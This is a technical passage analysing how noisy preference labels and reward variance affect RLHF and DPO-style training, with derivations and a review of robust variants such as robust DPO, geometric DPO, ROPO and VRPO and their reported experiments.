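Research on policy gradients also recommends variance, in this case the variance of the reward across the policy's own responses to a prompt. The two email summaries show why. Let the policy write the first with probability $a$ and the second with probability $1-a$, and let the reward model's scores differ by $\Delta$. Then

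$$\mathrm{Var}(r)=a(1-a)\Delta^2,\qquad \nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r]=a(1-a)\,\Delta\,d.$$

Both are small if the scores are nearly equal or if the policy almost always writes the same summary. If it writes the better summary 1% of the time, the gradient is about 25 times smaller than at 50% for the same $\Delta$ and $d$, although the policy has more to gain.

The PVar theorem adapts a proof from *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) of a more general result, that the gradient for a prompt has length at most $6L\gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(r)^{1/3}$. Razin, Zhou and colleagues also found many prompts with low average reward and almost no reward variance in three of the seven datasets of a text-generation benchmark, and reinforcement learning barely improved the rewards on these prompts. Adam doesn't solve the problem, because it rescales the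 gradient of a whole batch, so such a prompt still contributes little compared with the others. A short phase of supervised training before reinforcement learning helped more. On some datasets, using only 1% of the inputs in this phase let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached when the phase used all of them.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, extend the result from a single gradient to training time. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $\mathrm{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum ten times as long. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still make training slow if its scores are too close together. Scaling up the scores also raises the variance, so the experiments normalise them before comparing models.

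This theory uses fixed scores, so it contains no label noise, and it assumes exact gradients. Reward variance measures how much scores differ between responses, whereas label variance measures how much judgments vary when people compare the same pair again. The 2025 paper also warns against confusing reward variance with the variance of gradient estimates.

Reward variance is much closer to PVar. If Bradley-Terry holds and the reward gaps $\Delta$ are small, $p-\frac12\approx\Delta/4$, and PVar is about one-eighth of the reward variance. The two diverge when a prompt occasionally produces a response with a very low score, because such scores can raise the reward variance without limit, while preference probabilities stay between 0 and 1.

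Label noise can even increase reward variance through the reward model. If all the responses to a prompt are equally good but their fitted scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, the expected reward variance is 0.09 instead of zero. The policy gradient is then nonzero, and it moves the policy towards the responses whose scores the errors happened to raise.

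## Which methods change the mean of the update, and which its variance?

When two equally good responses get different scores by chance, training still favours one of them. Developers try to limit this effect by collecting more labels, adjusting the labels they have or changing the loss. Some of these methods change the mean of the update, some change its variance, and many change both. The distinction matters because collecting more data averages out the variance but does not correct an error in the mean.

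To compare the methods on a single pair, it's enough to know the mean of the update coefficient, its variance, and the value of $s$ at which the mean is zero, which is where training settles. The table omits a factor of $\beta$ from the means and $\beta^2$ from the variances. In the table, $q_k$ is the chance that most of $k$ recorded labels are 1, $\hat p$ is a fixed soft label, and $\rho'=\sigma((2\hat p-1)u)$.

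| Method | What it does | Mean | Variance | Rests at $s=$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | uses one recorded label | $q-s$ | $q(1-q)$ | $q$ |
| Vote share | averages $k$ labels | $q-s$ | $q(1-q)/k$ | $q$ |
| Majority vote | keeps only the winner of $k$ labels | $q_k-s$ | $q_k(1-q_k)$ | $q_k$ |
| Soft label | replaces the label with $\hat p$ | $\hat p-s$ | 0 | $\hat p$ |
| Conservative DPO | pulls every label towards one half | $\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)q-s$ | $(1-2\varepsilon)^2q(1-q)$ | $\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)q$ |
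| Robust DPO | pushes every label away from one half | $p-s$ | $q(1-q)/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ | $p$ |
| Geometric DPO | multiplies the margin by $2\hat p-1$ | $(2\hat p-1)(1-\rho')$ | 0 | 1, if $\hat p>\frac12$ |
| Symmetric (sigmoid) loss | gives both labels steps of equal size | $(2q-1)\,s(1-s)$ | $4q(1-q)\,s^2(1-s)^2$ | 1, if $q>\frac12$ |

### Asking more people

If $k$ people label each pair independently, DPO can train on the share who choose the first response. The average update is still zero at the same policy, but the variance of the label is divided by $k$. For example, if each person chooses the first response with probability $p=0.7$ and the labels are recorded without error, using five people instead of one reduces the variance from 0.21 to 0.042.

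A dataset may keep only the majority verdict. With five votes and $p=0.7$, the first response wins with probability

$$\binom53\,0.7^3\,0.3^2+\binom54\,0.7^4\,0.3+0.7^5\approx0.84.$$

DPO trained on such verdicts therefore converges to $s=0.84$, with a margin of 1.64 instead of 0.85. The verdict's variance is 0.137, more than three times that of the vote share, because a five-to-nothing vote and a three-to-two vote produce the same verdict.

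Whether 0.84 is a mistake depends on why people disagreed. If everyone prefers the first response but a tenth of the labels are wrong, the vote share averages 0.9 and the majority verdict averages 0.99, which is closer to the true value of 1. If 30% of people really prefer the second response, the majority verdict of 0.84 overstates the 70% preference for the first.

More votes per pair also mean fewer pairs for the same money. Suppose a developer can afford $N$ labels and spends $k$ on each of $N/k$ pairs. Let $L$ be the part of one update's total variance that comes from labels and $B$ the part that comes from differences between pairs. The average update then has variance

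$$\frac{L/k+B}{N/k}=\frac{L+kB}{N}.$$

Label noise contributes the same variance for every $k$, while the other part of the variance grows with $k$. If new pairs cost nothing, one label per pair gives the average update with the lowest variance. Repeated votes become worthwhile when pairs are scarce or training makes many passes. Training repeatedly on a single label drives the margin towards infinity, whereas a four-to-one vote stops it at $s=0.8$.

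### Replacing the label with a probability

A developer who knew $p$ could use it as a soft label. Every update would then have the coefficient $\beta(p-s)$, which equals the mean coefficient under DPO but has no variance from the label. Using an estimate $\hat p$ also removes this variance, but adds an error of $\beta(\hat p-p)$ to the coefficient of every update.

At $p=0.7$, a judge's soft label that is off by 0.1 has the same average squared error as the mean of 21 votes, more than most people can pay for. However, the judge's errors may be correlated across pairs, while those of votes are independent. A judge that overrates long answers makes the same mistake on many pairs, so its errors push the parameters in a common direction and averaging does not remove them.

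*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* takes its soft labels from PaLM 2-L, a Google language model. The researchers give the model the prompt and both responses, then compare the probabilities it assigns to "(1)" and "(2)" as the preferred answer. They average over both orders of the responses because models used as judges tend to favour whichever response is in a particular position.

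The resulting number describes the judge's certainty, which may differ from the share of people who prefer the response. On popular preference datasets, most of PaLM's labels were around 0.95 to 1. The rate at which people agree limits how many such labels can match human preferences. If two people agree on 73% of pairs, as the researchers in the early summarisation work did, at most 57% of pairs can have a $p$ of 0.95 or more for the favourite. A judge that gave such labels to many more pairs would be overconfident about people's preferences.

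### Correcting for a known flip rate

Suppose the developer knows the flip rate $\varepsilon$ but not which labels are wrong. Write $\tilde z$ for the recorded label. Conservative DPO treats a recorded 1 as $1-\varepsilon$ and a recorded 0 as $\varepsilon$, so it trains on

$$\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,\tilde z.$$

This is the soft-label loss with equal uncertainty about every pair. Since $\tilde z$ has mean $q$ and variance $q(1-q)$, the adjusted label has mean $\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)q$ and variance $(1-2\varepsilon)^2q(1-q)$.

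As a correction for flips, this goes the wrong way. Flips have already pulled the probability from $p$ towards one half, and conservative DPO pulls it again. With $p=0.8$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the recorded labels have $q=0.74$, and conservative DPO rests at $0.1+0.8\times0.74=0.692$. (The geometric-averaging paper suggests the same adjustment for vote shares when the noise rate is known, with the same drawback.)

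Robust DPO, the method that Chowdhury and colleagues propose, undoes the flips instead. Since $q=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)p$, the quantity whose average is $p$ is

$$\frac{\tilde z-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

At $\varepsilon=0.1$, a recorded 1 counts as 1.125 and a recorded 0 as −0.125. Neither is a probability, but their average is $0.74\times1.125-0.26\times0.125=0.8$. The method gets this effect by combining the DPO losses for both orders of the pair:

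$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\tilde z)-\varepsilon\,\ell(1-\tilde z)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The derivative of $\ell(\tilde z)$ with respect to the margin is $s-\tilde z$, so the derivative of the whole expression is $s-(\tilde z-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

| Method at $p=0.8$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | A recorded 1 counts as | A recorded 0 counts as | Rests at $s=$ | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
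| DPO without flips | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.160 |
| DPO | 1 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.192 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.692 | 0.123 |
| Robust DPO | 1.125 | −0.125 | 0.8 | 0.301 |

Robust DPO has the right mean and the largest variance. Dividing its loss by $1-2\varepsilon$ multiplies the variance by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which is 1.6 at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 25 at $\varepsilon=0.4$. Chowdhury and colleagues remark that the variance of their loss stays below a constant however close $\varepsilon$ is to one half, which is true of the loss before this division. Leaving out the division doesn't help, because the mean and the standard deviation then shrink by the same factor.

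At the first step, the three losses hardly differ. Subtract $s=\frac12$ from the adjusted labels and they become

$$(1-2\varepsilon)\big(\tilde z-\tfrac12\big),\qquad \tilde z-\tfrac12,\qquad \frac{\tilde z-\frac12}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

for conservative, ordinary and robust DPO. These are the same update at three lengths, and the ratio of mean to standard deviation is 0.55 for all of them. As with the constants in front of IPO's loss, the length matters little once the learning rate is tuned. The methods come apart only later, because they rest at different values of $s$.

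### What robust DPO costs

Correcting the mean takes more data. Chowdhury and colleagues consider policies whose log-probabilities are linear in features of the text, up to a normalising constant. They prove that the shortfall in reward is at most proportional to $1/\big[(1-2\varepsilon)\sqrt n\big]$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. Keeping this bound the same as at $\varepsilon=0$ takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons, or 25 times as many at $\varepsilon=0.4$.

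For one pair, this factor is exact if people are evenly split. For clearer preferences the variance grows by more, for example by a factor of 1.9 at $p=0.8$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. Flips reduce the Fisher information by the same ratio as the variance grows, so with many labels on a single pair, robust DPO uses all the information that remains after the flips.

Repeated passes cause a different problem. For a recorded 1 at $\varepsilon=0.1$, the coefficient is $\beta(1.125-s)$, which never falls below $0.125\beta$. If training reuses that label, the margin grows linearly with the number of updates, whereas in DPO it grows logarithmically. With an effective step of $\eta_u=0.1$, the margin passes 125 after 10,000 updates, compared with 6.9 for DPO. The loss on such a pair has no minimum, and the proof avoids this by assuming that the parameters stay within a fixed range.

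Conservative DPO stops at $s=0.9$ on the same reused label, a margin of 2.2, so it guards reasonably well against memorising labels, though it corrects poorly for flipped labels.

Chowdhury and colleagues also write down a third loss and reject it. It uses $m=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)s$, the chance that the record shows a 1 according to the model, and maximises the likelihood of the recorded label. The coefficient on the margin's gradient is

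$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,s(1-s)}{m(1-m)}\,(\tilde z-m).$$

They object that this loss is a biased estimate of the loss on clean labels. Its value is biased, but this doesn't affect where training settles, because the average coefficient is zero when $m=q$, which means $s=p$. The coefficient also shrinks toward zero at large margins whichever label was recorded, so a reused label can't increase the margin at a constant rate. Based on this algebra, the loss they rejected seems better when training makes several passes.

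### The film-review experiment

To test robust DPO, Chowdhury and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue film reviews from their first 20 tokens. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward. They kept 12,000 pairs with a clear difference in reward, trained on 10,000 of them and flipped 40% of the labels at random. The table shows the mean reward of each policy's reviews.

| Method | 200 steps | 400 steps | 1,000 steps |
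|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| SLiC | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Robust DPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

At $\varepsilon=0.4$, Robust DPO counts a recorded 1 as 3 and a recorded 0 as −2, which multiplies the variance by 25. Surprisingly, it still matches training on clean labels.

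Noise is easy to average out in this task because a higher reward always means a more positive review, so many pairs probably push the parameters in a similar direction. At the first step, the ratio of the update's mean to its standard deviation is 0.20 per label for all three DPO variants. The first 200 steps use 3,200 labels, and if they all pushed in the same direction, the ratio for their sum would be above 11. The signs of the updates would then be clear despite the flipped labels, and the resting point would matter more than the variance.

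The higher-scoring review always won before the flips, so $p=1$ and $q=0.6$. DPO rests at $s=0.6$, conservative DPO at 0.52 and robust DPO at 1. Conservative DPO's target margin is therefore only 0.08, close to the reference model's, while robust DPO can keep pushing the policy towards positive reviews. Because the classifier's score can't exceed 1, the reported reward doesn't penalise robust DPO for pushing too far.

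The paper's standard deviations don't show whether training was stable. DPO's final score of 0.88 has a standard deviation of 0.32, which describes variation among reviews, not among training runs. It is what one would get if 88% of reviews scored about 1 and the rest about 0.

Resting points don't fully explain how well these methods perform. When Chowdhury and colleagues applied the same corrections to a reward model and then ran PPO, the mean reward was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with the conservative loss and 0.94 with the robust loss. The conservative loss did better than the ordinary loss even though its fitted reward gaps should be smaller.

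The experiments on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data used no added label flips and set $\varepsilon=0.1$ for both corrections. For Llama-2-7B, DPO improved on the starting model's win rate by 45.8%, conservative DPO by 39.2% and robust DPO by 51.2%. This ranking could mean that about a tenth of the labels are wrong, but a method that simply trains towards larger margins could produce the same ranking. A comparison with DPO at several values of $\beta$ and several learning rates would help separate these explanations.

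### Geometric averaging

A soft label can also scale the margin. Geometric DPO replaces the two responses' probabilities in the loss with weighted geometric averages of both. For the "winner" it uses $\pi(y_1)^{\hat p}\,\pi(y_2)^{1-\hat p}$, and for the "loser" it exchanges the exponents. In the difference of logarithms, most of this cancels:

$$\hat p\log\pi(y_1)+(1-\hat p)\log\pi(y_2)-(1-\hat p)\log\pi(y_1)-\hat p\log\pi(y_2)=(2\hat p-1)\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}.$$

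The same happens for the reference model, so the loss is $-\log\sigma\big((2\hat p-1)u\big)$. Its coefficient, again without $\beta$, is

$$(2\hat p-1)(1-\rho'),\qquad \rho'=\sigma\big((2\hat p-1)u\big).$$

At $u=0$, $\rho'$ is one half and the coefficient is $\hat p-\frac12$, the same as in ordinary soft-label training. With $\hat p=0.7$, soft-label training stops at $s=0.7$, a margin of 0.85, but the geometric coefficient is still 0.17 there. The geometric coefficient remains positive at every margin, so even $\hat p=0.51$ eventually sends $s$ to 1, and the soft label affects only how quickly this happens.

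Geometric DPO reaches small margins more slowly than DPO but can reach large ones faster. Its scaled margin $(2\hat p-1)u$ follows the same path as DPO's margin on a label of 1, with an effective step $(2\hat p-1)^2$ times as large. At $\hat p=0.7$ and $\eta_u=0.1$, geometric DPO needs 46 updates to reach a margin of 0.85, and DPO needs 22. To reach a margin of 5, geometric DPO needs about 520 updates and DPO needs about 1,500, because shrinking the margin inside the loss also delays the point at which the loss flattens.

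In practice, geometric DPO uses a larger $\beta$ than DPO. On one dataset, geometric DPO did best at $\beta=0.3$ and DPO at 0.1. At those settings, geometric DPO's first step is larger than DPO's where $\hat p$ exceeds two thirds and smaller elsewhere. The paper describes this as an implicit filter.

The experiments fine-tuned PaLM 2-XS, a small model, on summaries, conversations and everyday plans. PaLM 2-L produced the soft labels, generated the baseline answers for comparison with the trained model's, and judged the comparisons. The skewed version of the planning data leaves out labels of 0.8 and above.

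| Data | DPO | Conservative DPO with $\hat p$ | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Plans | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Plans, skewed | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |

Geometric DPO gains a modest two or three points over DPO on every dataset. The comparison provides little evidence about label noise, because the researchers used a threshold to turn the judge's probability into a binary label for DPO. A pair with $\hat p=0.7$ always got a 1, so repeating the labelling would have produced the same labels.

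Conservative DPO does worst where moderate labels are common, and the paper objects to matching $p$ on this basis. Its example has 100 possible actions whose reward rises steadily from one end to the other. Most of the training data cluster around the 20th and 70th actions. Conservative DPO reproduces the preference probabilities accurately, but its policy still peaks in the low-reward cluster, so a model that always writes its most probable output would write a poor one. DPO and geometric DPO move the peak to the high-reward region.

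Predicting preferences well doesn't guarantee that a policy will write good responses. On plans, conservative DPO predicted the judge's choices best of the three on average, including choices between answers from unfamiliar models, but it wrote the worst plans. Matching $p$ isn't necessarily the cause. In the toy problem, the policy is the data distribution multiplied by $e^{r}$, so accurate rewards give the correct optimum for that strength of KL penalty. If the optimum stays too close to the data, the developer can weaken the penalty. With $\beta=0.1$, fitting a probability of 0.7 exactly already multiplies the odds between two responses by about 4,800.

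The toy result for DPO also depends on how the researchers chose the binary labels. If they had drawn the labels at random with probability $p$, DPO would have had the same average loss as conservative DPO and, with 500,000 training examples, would have learned nearly the same policy. It learned a different one, which suggests that the researchers always labeled the likelier winner as preferred.

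The paper's second objection is that when two responses are equally good ($\hat p=0.5$), conservative DPO forces their likelihoods to be balanced, while geometric DPO does not update on the pair. However, conservative DPO balances the responses' log-ratios to the reference model, not their likelihoods. If the reference model generates one response ten times as often as the other, the trained policy keeps that ratio, which is optimal under the KL-regularised objective when the two rewards are equal.

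The researchers also tried soft labels taken from the policy itself, with $\hat p=s$. Conservative DPO learns nothing from these labels because its coefficient is $s-s=0$. Geometric DPO pushes the policy further towards whichever response it already favours. DPO got worse in this test, while geometric DPO improved noticeably even though the labels contained no new information about what people want.

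### Losses that don't need the flip rate

Robust DPO needs to know $\varepsilon$. A symmetric loss, for which the losses under the two possible labels add up to a constant, doesn't. One example charges $1-s$ for a recorded 1 and $s$ for a recorded 0. The slope of $s$ with respect to the margin is $s(1-s)$, so the two labels produce coefficients of $+s(1-s)$ and $-s(1-s)$, and the mean is

$$(2q-1)\,s(1-s)=(1-2\varepsilon)(2p-1)\,s(1-s).$$

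A constant flip rate below one half multiplies the average update on every pair by the same positive number, so the average gradient over the dataset keeps its direction and the best parameters do not change. If flip rates vary by pair, the factors differ and this argument fails. With DPO, a constant flip rate scales the average update on every pair equally only at the first step, when every $s$ is one half.

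In DPO, the noise remains after the average update has vanished. With the symmetric loss, the noise and the average update shrink together, so the ratio of mean to standard deviation stays at $(2q-1)/\big(2\sqrt{q(1-q)}\big)$.

With the symmetric loss, however, the model learns only which response is more popular. The loss pushes $s$ to 1 whether 51% or 99% of labels favor that response. It also corrects confident mistakes slowly. If the model has $s=0.05$ on a pair that everyone judges the other way, the symmetric coefficient is 0.05, while DPO's is 0.95.

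Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, combine the symmetric loss with DPO's. Apart from a constant, their coefficient has the mean

$$(q-s)+\alpha\,(2q-1)\,s(1-s),$$

and their main experiments use $\alpha=14$. The DPO part keeps the resting point below 1, but not by much:

| $q$ | DPO rests at | ROPO's loss rests at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.965 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.978 |

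At $p=0.8$, flipping a tenth of the labels lowers DPO's converged preference probability from 0.8 to 0.74, and ROPO's only from 0.978 to 0.965. The drawback is that ROPO also turns a narrow majority of 55% into a clear preference. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that ROPO's DPO component may help avoid discrimination against minorities.

ROPO also filters its data. After a round of training, it drops the 20% of pairs with the largest losses. For each dropped prompt, it samples three new responses, assumes that the original responses are better, and adds the new pair with the smallest loss. In one test with Llama-2-7B, 60% of the pairs with the highest ROPO loss had flipped labels, compared with about 34% of those with the highest DPO loss. But the filter can also remove real disagreement, because an annotator's sincere minority choice can produce as large a loss as a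 misclick.

The table gives win rates after Liang and colleagues flipped 0%, 20% and 40% of the labels. The win rates are against an older OpenAI model for UltraFeedback and against the dataset's preferred summaries for Reddit.

| Data and model | DPO | Robust DPO | ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B | 90.6, 86.2, 82.7 | 87.0, 84.5, 83.2 | 91.1, 88.6, 87.7 |
| Reddit summaries, Mistral-7B | 63.0, 56.8, 49.6 | 62.4, 54.4, 52.6 | 79.0, 77.8, 75.8 |
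| Reddit summaries, Llama-2-7B | 56.8, 42.4, 35.2 | 54.8, 49.0, 46.0 | 78.8, 78.0, 79.2 |

ROPO barely suffers from the flips. Robust DPO does much less well than on film reviews, even though the researchers searched for the best $\varepsilon$ at each noise level. It beats DPO clearly at 40% flips only with Llama-2-7B. (The paper also reports poor results for conservative DPO, but it prints that loss with the larger weight on the reversed order of each pair. If the code did the same, the baseline is not a fair one.)

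On Reddit summaries, ROPO is 16 to 22 points ahead even without added label flips. Liang and colleagues interpret such a lead as a sign of noise in the original data. ROPO's new responses and filter could also produce it, so the gap doesn't show how much natural noise there is.

In an ablation on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, changing only the loss raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%. Adding filtering raised it to 88.1%, and adding the new responses lowered it slightly to 87.7%. The loss accounts for most of the improvement, although the paper calls filtering the most effective part. Without flips, the new loss alone scored 1.4 points below DPO, perhaps because it ignores how strong a preference is, or perhaps by chance, since the test had only 805 prompts.

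### Adding a second preference model

All these methods change how a label affects its own pair's contribution to the update. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO), which uses other pairs to reduce the variance of the estimate. VRPO first trains an auxiliary model to predict the preference probability $\hat p$ of any pair. This model can be larger than the main one, or can avoid the Bradley-Terry assumption. VRPO then takes the ordinary loss on a labelled pair, subtracts that pair's expected loss under the auxiliary model, and adds the average expected loss on new pairs sampled from the reference policy for the same prompt.

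With the logistic loss, the update becomes

$$\beta(z-s)d-\beta(\hat p-s)d+\mathbb{E}_*\big[\beta(\hat p_*-s_*)d_*\big]=\beta(z-\hat p)\,d+\mathbb{E}_*\big[\beta(\hat p_*-s_*)d_*\big],$$

where the stars mark the fresh pairs. If the labelled responses also came from the reference policy, the two terms containing $\hat p$ cancel on average, and the mean is DPO's however bad the auxiliary model is.

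If the auxiliary model is perfect, so that $\hat p=p$, the first term has mean zero and covariance $\beta^2p(1-p)\,dd^\top$, which is all of the original label noise. VRPO then removes only the variation of $\beta(p-s)d$ between different response pairs for the same prompt. It therefore reduces the noise from the choice of response pairs to label, but not the noise in the labels themselves. At the InstructGPT labellers' level of agreement, label noise accounts for more than half of the average squared coefficient at the first step.

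Consistent with this, Ye and colleagues prove in their main theorem that, with $n$ labelled pairs, the variance of the fitted parameters falls by a term of order $1/n$, up to two error terms. The reduction depends on how much the average gradient differs between response pairs for the same prompt. It is zero if the reference policy always produces the same response. It is also zero if the main model can represent the preferences exactly, because then $s=p$ on every pair and the differences vanish. Another theorem shows that lower variance reduces the expected shortfall in reward.

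One error term is proportional to the auxiliary model's squared error divided by $n$. This term becomes negligible if the model improves as data accumulate, but if the model's error stays the same, the term remains of the same order as the benefit and could outweigh it.

Ye and colleagues approximate the average over fresh pairs by sampling a pair of responses from the reference policy. If they draw a single pair per prompt and reuse it, that pair adds back as much variance as the method removed, even with a perfect auxiliary model. With $M$ fresh pairs, $1/M$ of the original variance remains, so drawing new pairs on every pass would help.

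On Anthropic's dialogue data, a GPT model preferred VRPO's answers to DPO's in 78% to 81% of comparisons and to robust DPO's in 59% to 72%, depending on the sampling temperature. VRPO used a hinge loss in these comparisons, but it also beat DPO with the same loss in 81% to 84% of cases, so the choice of loss doesn't explain the gain. The auxiliary model might explain it, since VRPO trains on extra responses using predictions from this more flexible preference model. Comparing VRPO with a baseline that used those predictions as ordinary soft labels would show how much of the gain comes from them. On Reddit summaries, where the reference policy differed from the one that wrote the labelled responses, VRPO still won more than half of its comparisons with DPO, but by a smaller margin.

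A test on film reviews is harder to reconcile with the theory. One version of VRPO used DPO's fitted reward as the auxiliary model and achieved a higher reward than DPO. If both runs use the logistic loss with the same $\beta$, and DPO has converged, then $\hat p$ equals DPO's final $s$ on every pair. At DPO's solution, the first term of the update averages zero over the labelled data because DPO has minimised its loss there, and the second term is zero because $\hat p_*=s_*$. VRPO's average update would therefore be zero at that solution. The improvement must then come from something else, such as a DPO run that stopped before it converged.

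## Does it matter which labels are wrong?

Most of these corrections assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong, which is the less harmful case. A constant flip rate $\varepsilon$ below one half moves each pair's preference probability towards 0.5 but leaves the more popular response ahead. At DPO's first step, it shrinks every pair's average update by the same factor, $1-2\varepsilon$, so the policy still moves in the right direction. Errors concentrated on one type of pair can move the policy in the wrong direction, even if the total number of errors is the same.

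### A two-group example

Imagine a dataset of paired email summaries, with the shorter summary in each pair listed first. In 60% of pairs, 90% of people prefer the shorter summary. In the rest, 90% prefer the longer one. Suppose also that early in training the model distinguishes summaries only by length, so all pairs share the same direction vector $d$. The table shows the first DPO update with three sets of labels.

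| Errors | Labels favouring the shorter summary | Mean coefficient | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | $+0.080\beta$ | $0.244\beta^2$ |
| 18% of all labels, at random | 55.1% | $+0.051\beta$ | $0.247\beta^2$ |
| 30% of labels where people prefer the shorter summary, none elsewhere | 43.6% | $-0.064\beta$ | $0.246\beta^2$ |

Each pattern of error affects 18% of the labels. Random errors weaken the learned preference for shorter summaries, while concentrated errors reverse it. Yet no pair has a flip rate above 30%, and the more popular summary in every pair still receives most of the labels.

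When errors are concentrated, more data makes this worse. The chance that most labels favour longer summaries rises from 88% with 100 labels to more than 99.99% with 1,000. The problem is bias, an error in the mean, and it can't be detected from the variance, which is almost the same for both patterns of error.

A flip rate of $\varepsilon$ changes a label's average by $q-p=\varepsilon(1-2p)$. Write $\bar\varepsilon$ for the average flip rate over the dataset. The average update then changes by

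$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon(1-2p)\,d\big]=\beta\,\bar\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1-2p)\,d\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\varepsilon,\,(1-2p)\,d\big).$$

The first term is the effect the same number of errors would have if they were spread evenly. The covariance measures whether errors are more common on pairs that push the parameters in a particular direction. In the example the two terms are $-0.029\beta d$ and $-0.115\beta d$, so the pattern of errors contributes about four times as much to the bias as their number. The model probability $s$ doesn't appear in the formula, so the bias doesn't shrink as the model learns. Larger batches and smaller steps don't reduce it either.

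A model that can tell the two groups of emails apart could still learn the right preference in each, so the damage depends partly on what the model learns first. But if the flip rate in a group is above one half, even that model learns the wrong preference in that group.

According to the formula, errors do little harm when people split evenly on a pair, because $1-2p$ is then zero, or when the two responses are nearly identical, because $d$ is then small.

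### Equal error rates, different patterns

The harm from wrong labels varies widely between experiments. According to *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), Gao, Alon and Metzler reported in 2024 that raising the flip rate by 10% can reduce a language model's win rate by 30%. In Fu and Xue's iterative DPO experiment, flipping 10% of the labels reduced performance by only 1.4 points in the first round.

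Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, held the error rate fixed and varied which labels were wrong. A scripted teacher compared pairs of simulated robot movements and always preferred the one with the higher true return. They then flipped 10% to 40% of the teacher's labels, using different rules to choose which ones. They trained the robots with RIME, an algorithm that treats labels as suspect when they contradict its reward model's predictions and reverses some of them. The table shows average returns over five runs with 30% of labels flipped.

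| Labels flipped | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| On pairs of similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| On pairs where the reward model is least certain | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| By a mixture of similarity and uncertainty | 369 | 295 | 156 |
| Where the reward model finds the wrong label most believable | 550 | 408 | 85 |

For HalfCheetah and Quadruped, all eight non-random patterns in the study did more harm than random errors at this rate. For Walker, most did less harm, including the adversarial pattern in the last row, which was designed to get past RIME's filter. The drop from 473 to 182 for HalfCheetah is well beyond chance, but many of the other differences could be due to chance, because returns often varied by 100 to 200 points between runs.

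Li and colleagues report that at a 10% error rate, patterned errors were worse than random ones in 83% of comparisons. This is limited evidence, because there were only 24 comparisons and the eight for each robot all used the same five random-error runs. If those runs happened to go unusually well, every pattern would look harmful for that robot.

They also found that RIME often lost to at least one of three algorithms with no protection against noise. It failed to come first in 94% of cases for HalfCheetah, 63% for Walker and 56% for Quadruped. An algorithm picked at random from the four would fail to come first 75% of the time, so RIME did worse than chance on HalfCheetah and better than chance on the other two robots.

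A second set of experiments used vision-language models, which can interpret images, as the teachers. In CartPole, a task of balancing a pole, the smallest model mislabelled 45.8% of pairs, but the agent reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for random errors at the same rate. Returns closer to zero are better here. Most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical images, where the formula predicts little harm. But in four of the other five comparisons, the models' errors did more harm than random ones. For example, the middle-sized model mislabelled 7% of pairs and the agent's return was −158, compared with −22 for random errors. The results for the larger models come from single runs, so they don't establish a general rule.

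*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of label noise in language model training, both at a level of 40%, using Anthropic's harmlessness data. One flipped labels at random, and the other flipped them more often when the two responses had similar rewards. Plain DPO had almost the same win rate with both, 53.4% and 53.5%. The three methods designed to resist noise beat DPO in both cases, but each did about three points worse with the second kind.

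### Estimating how likely each label is to be wrong

If errors follow a pattern, a model may be able to learn it. Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), the method that Xu and colleagues propose, does this in four steps:

1. Assume that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model and that some later process flips each label with a probability $\varepsilon$ that depends on the pair.
2. Predict $\varepsilon$ with logistic regression from the responses' lengths, log-probabilities and implied rewards. These features don't depend on which response the label favours.
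3. Train the policy to make the recorded label likely, allowing for a possible flip.
4. Train the flip predictor first, then alternate between updating it and updating the policy.

This gives the loss that Chowdhury and colleagues considered and rejected, except that $\varepsilon$ now varies from pair to pair. Put the recorded winner first, so that $s$ is the model's probability for the recorded label before any flip, and $m=(1-\varepsilon)s+\varepsilon(1-s)$ is its probability once flips are possible. The update coefficient, leaving out $\beta$, is then

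$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,s(1-s)}{m}.$$

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, attach the flip rate to the annotator instead of the pair. Their method first computes the probability that a label is correct, given the policy's current belief and the annotator's estimated reliability, $1-\varepsilon$:

$$w=\frac{s(1-\varepsilon)}{m}.$$

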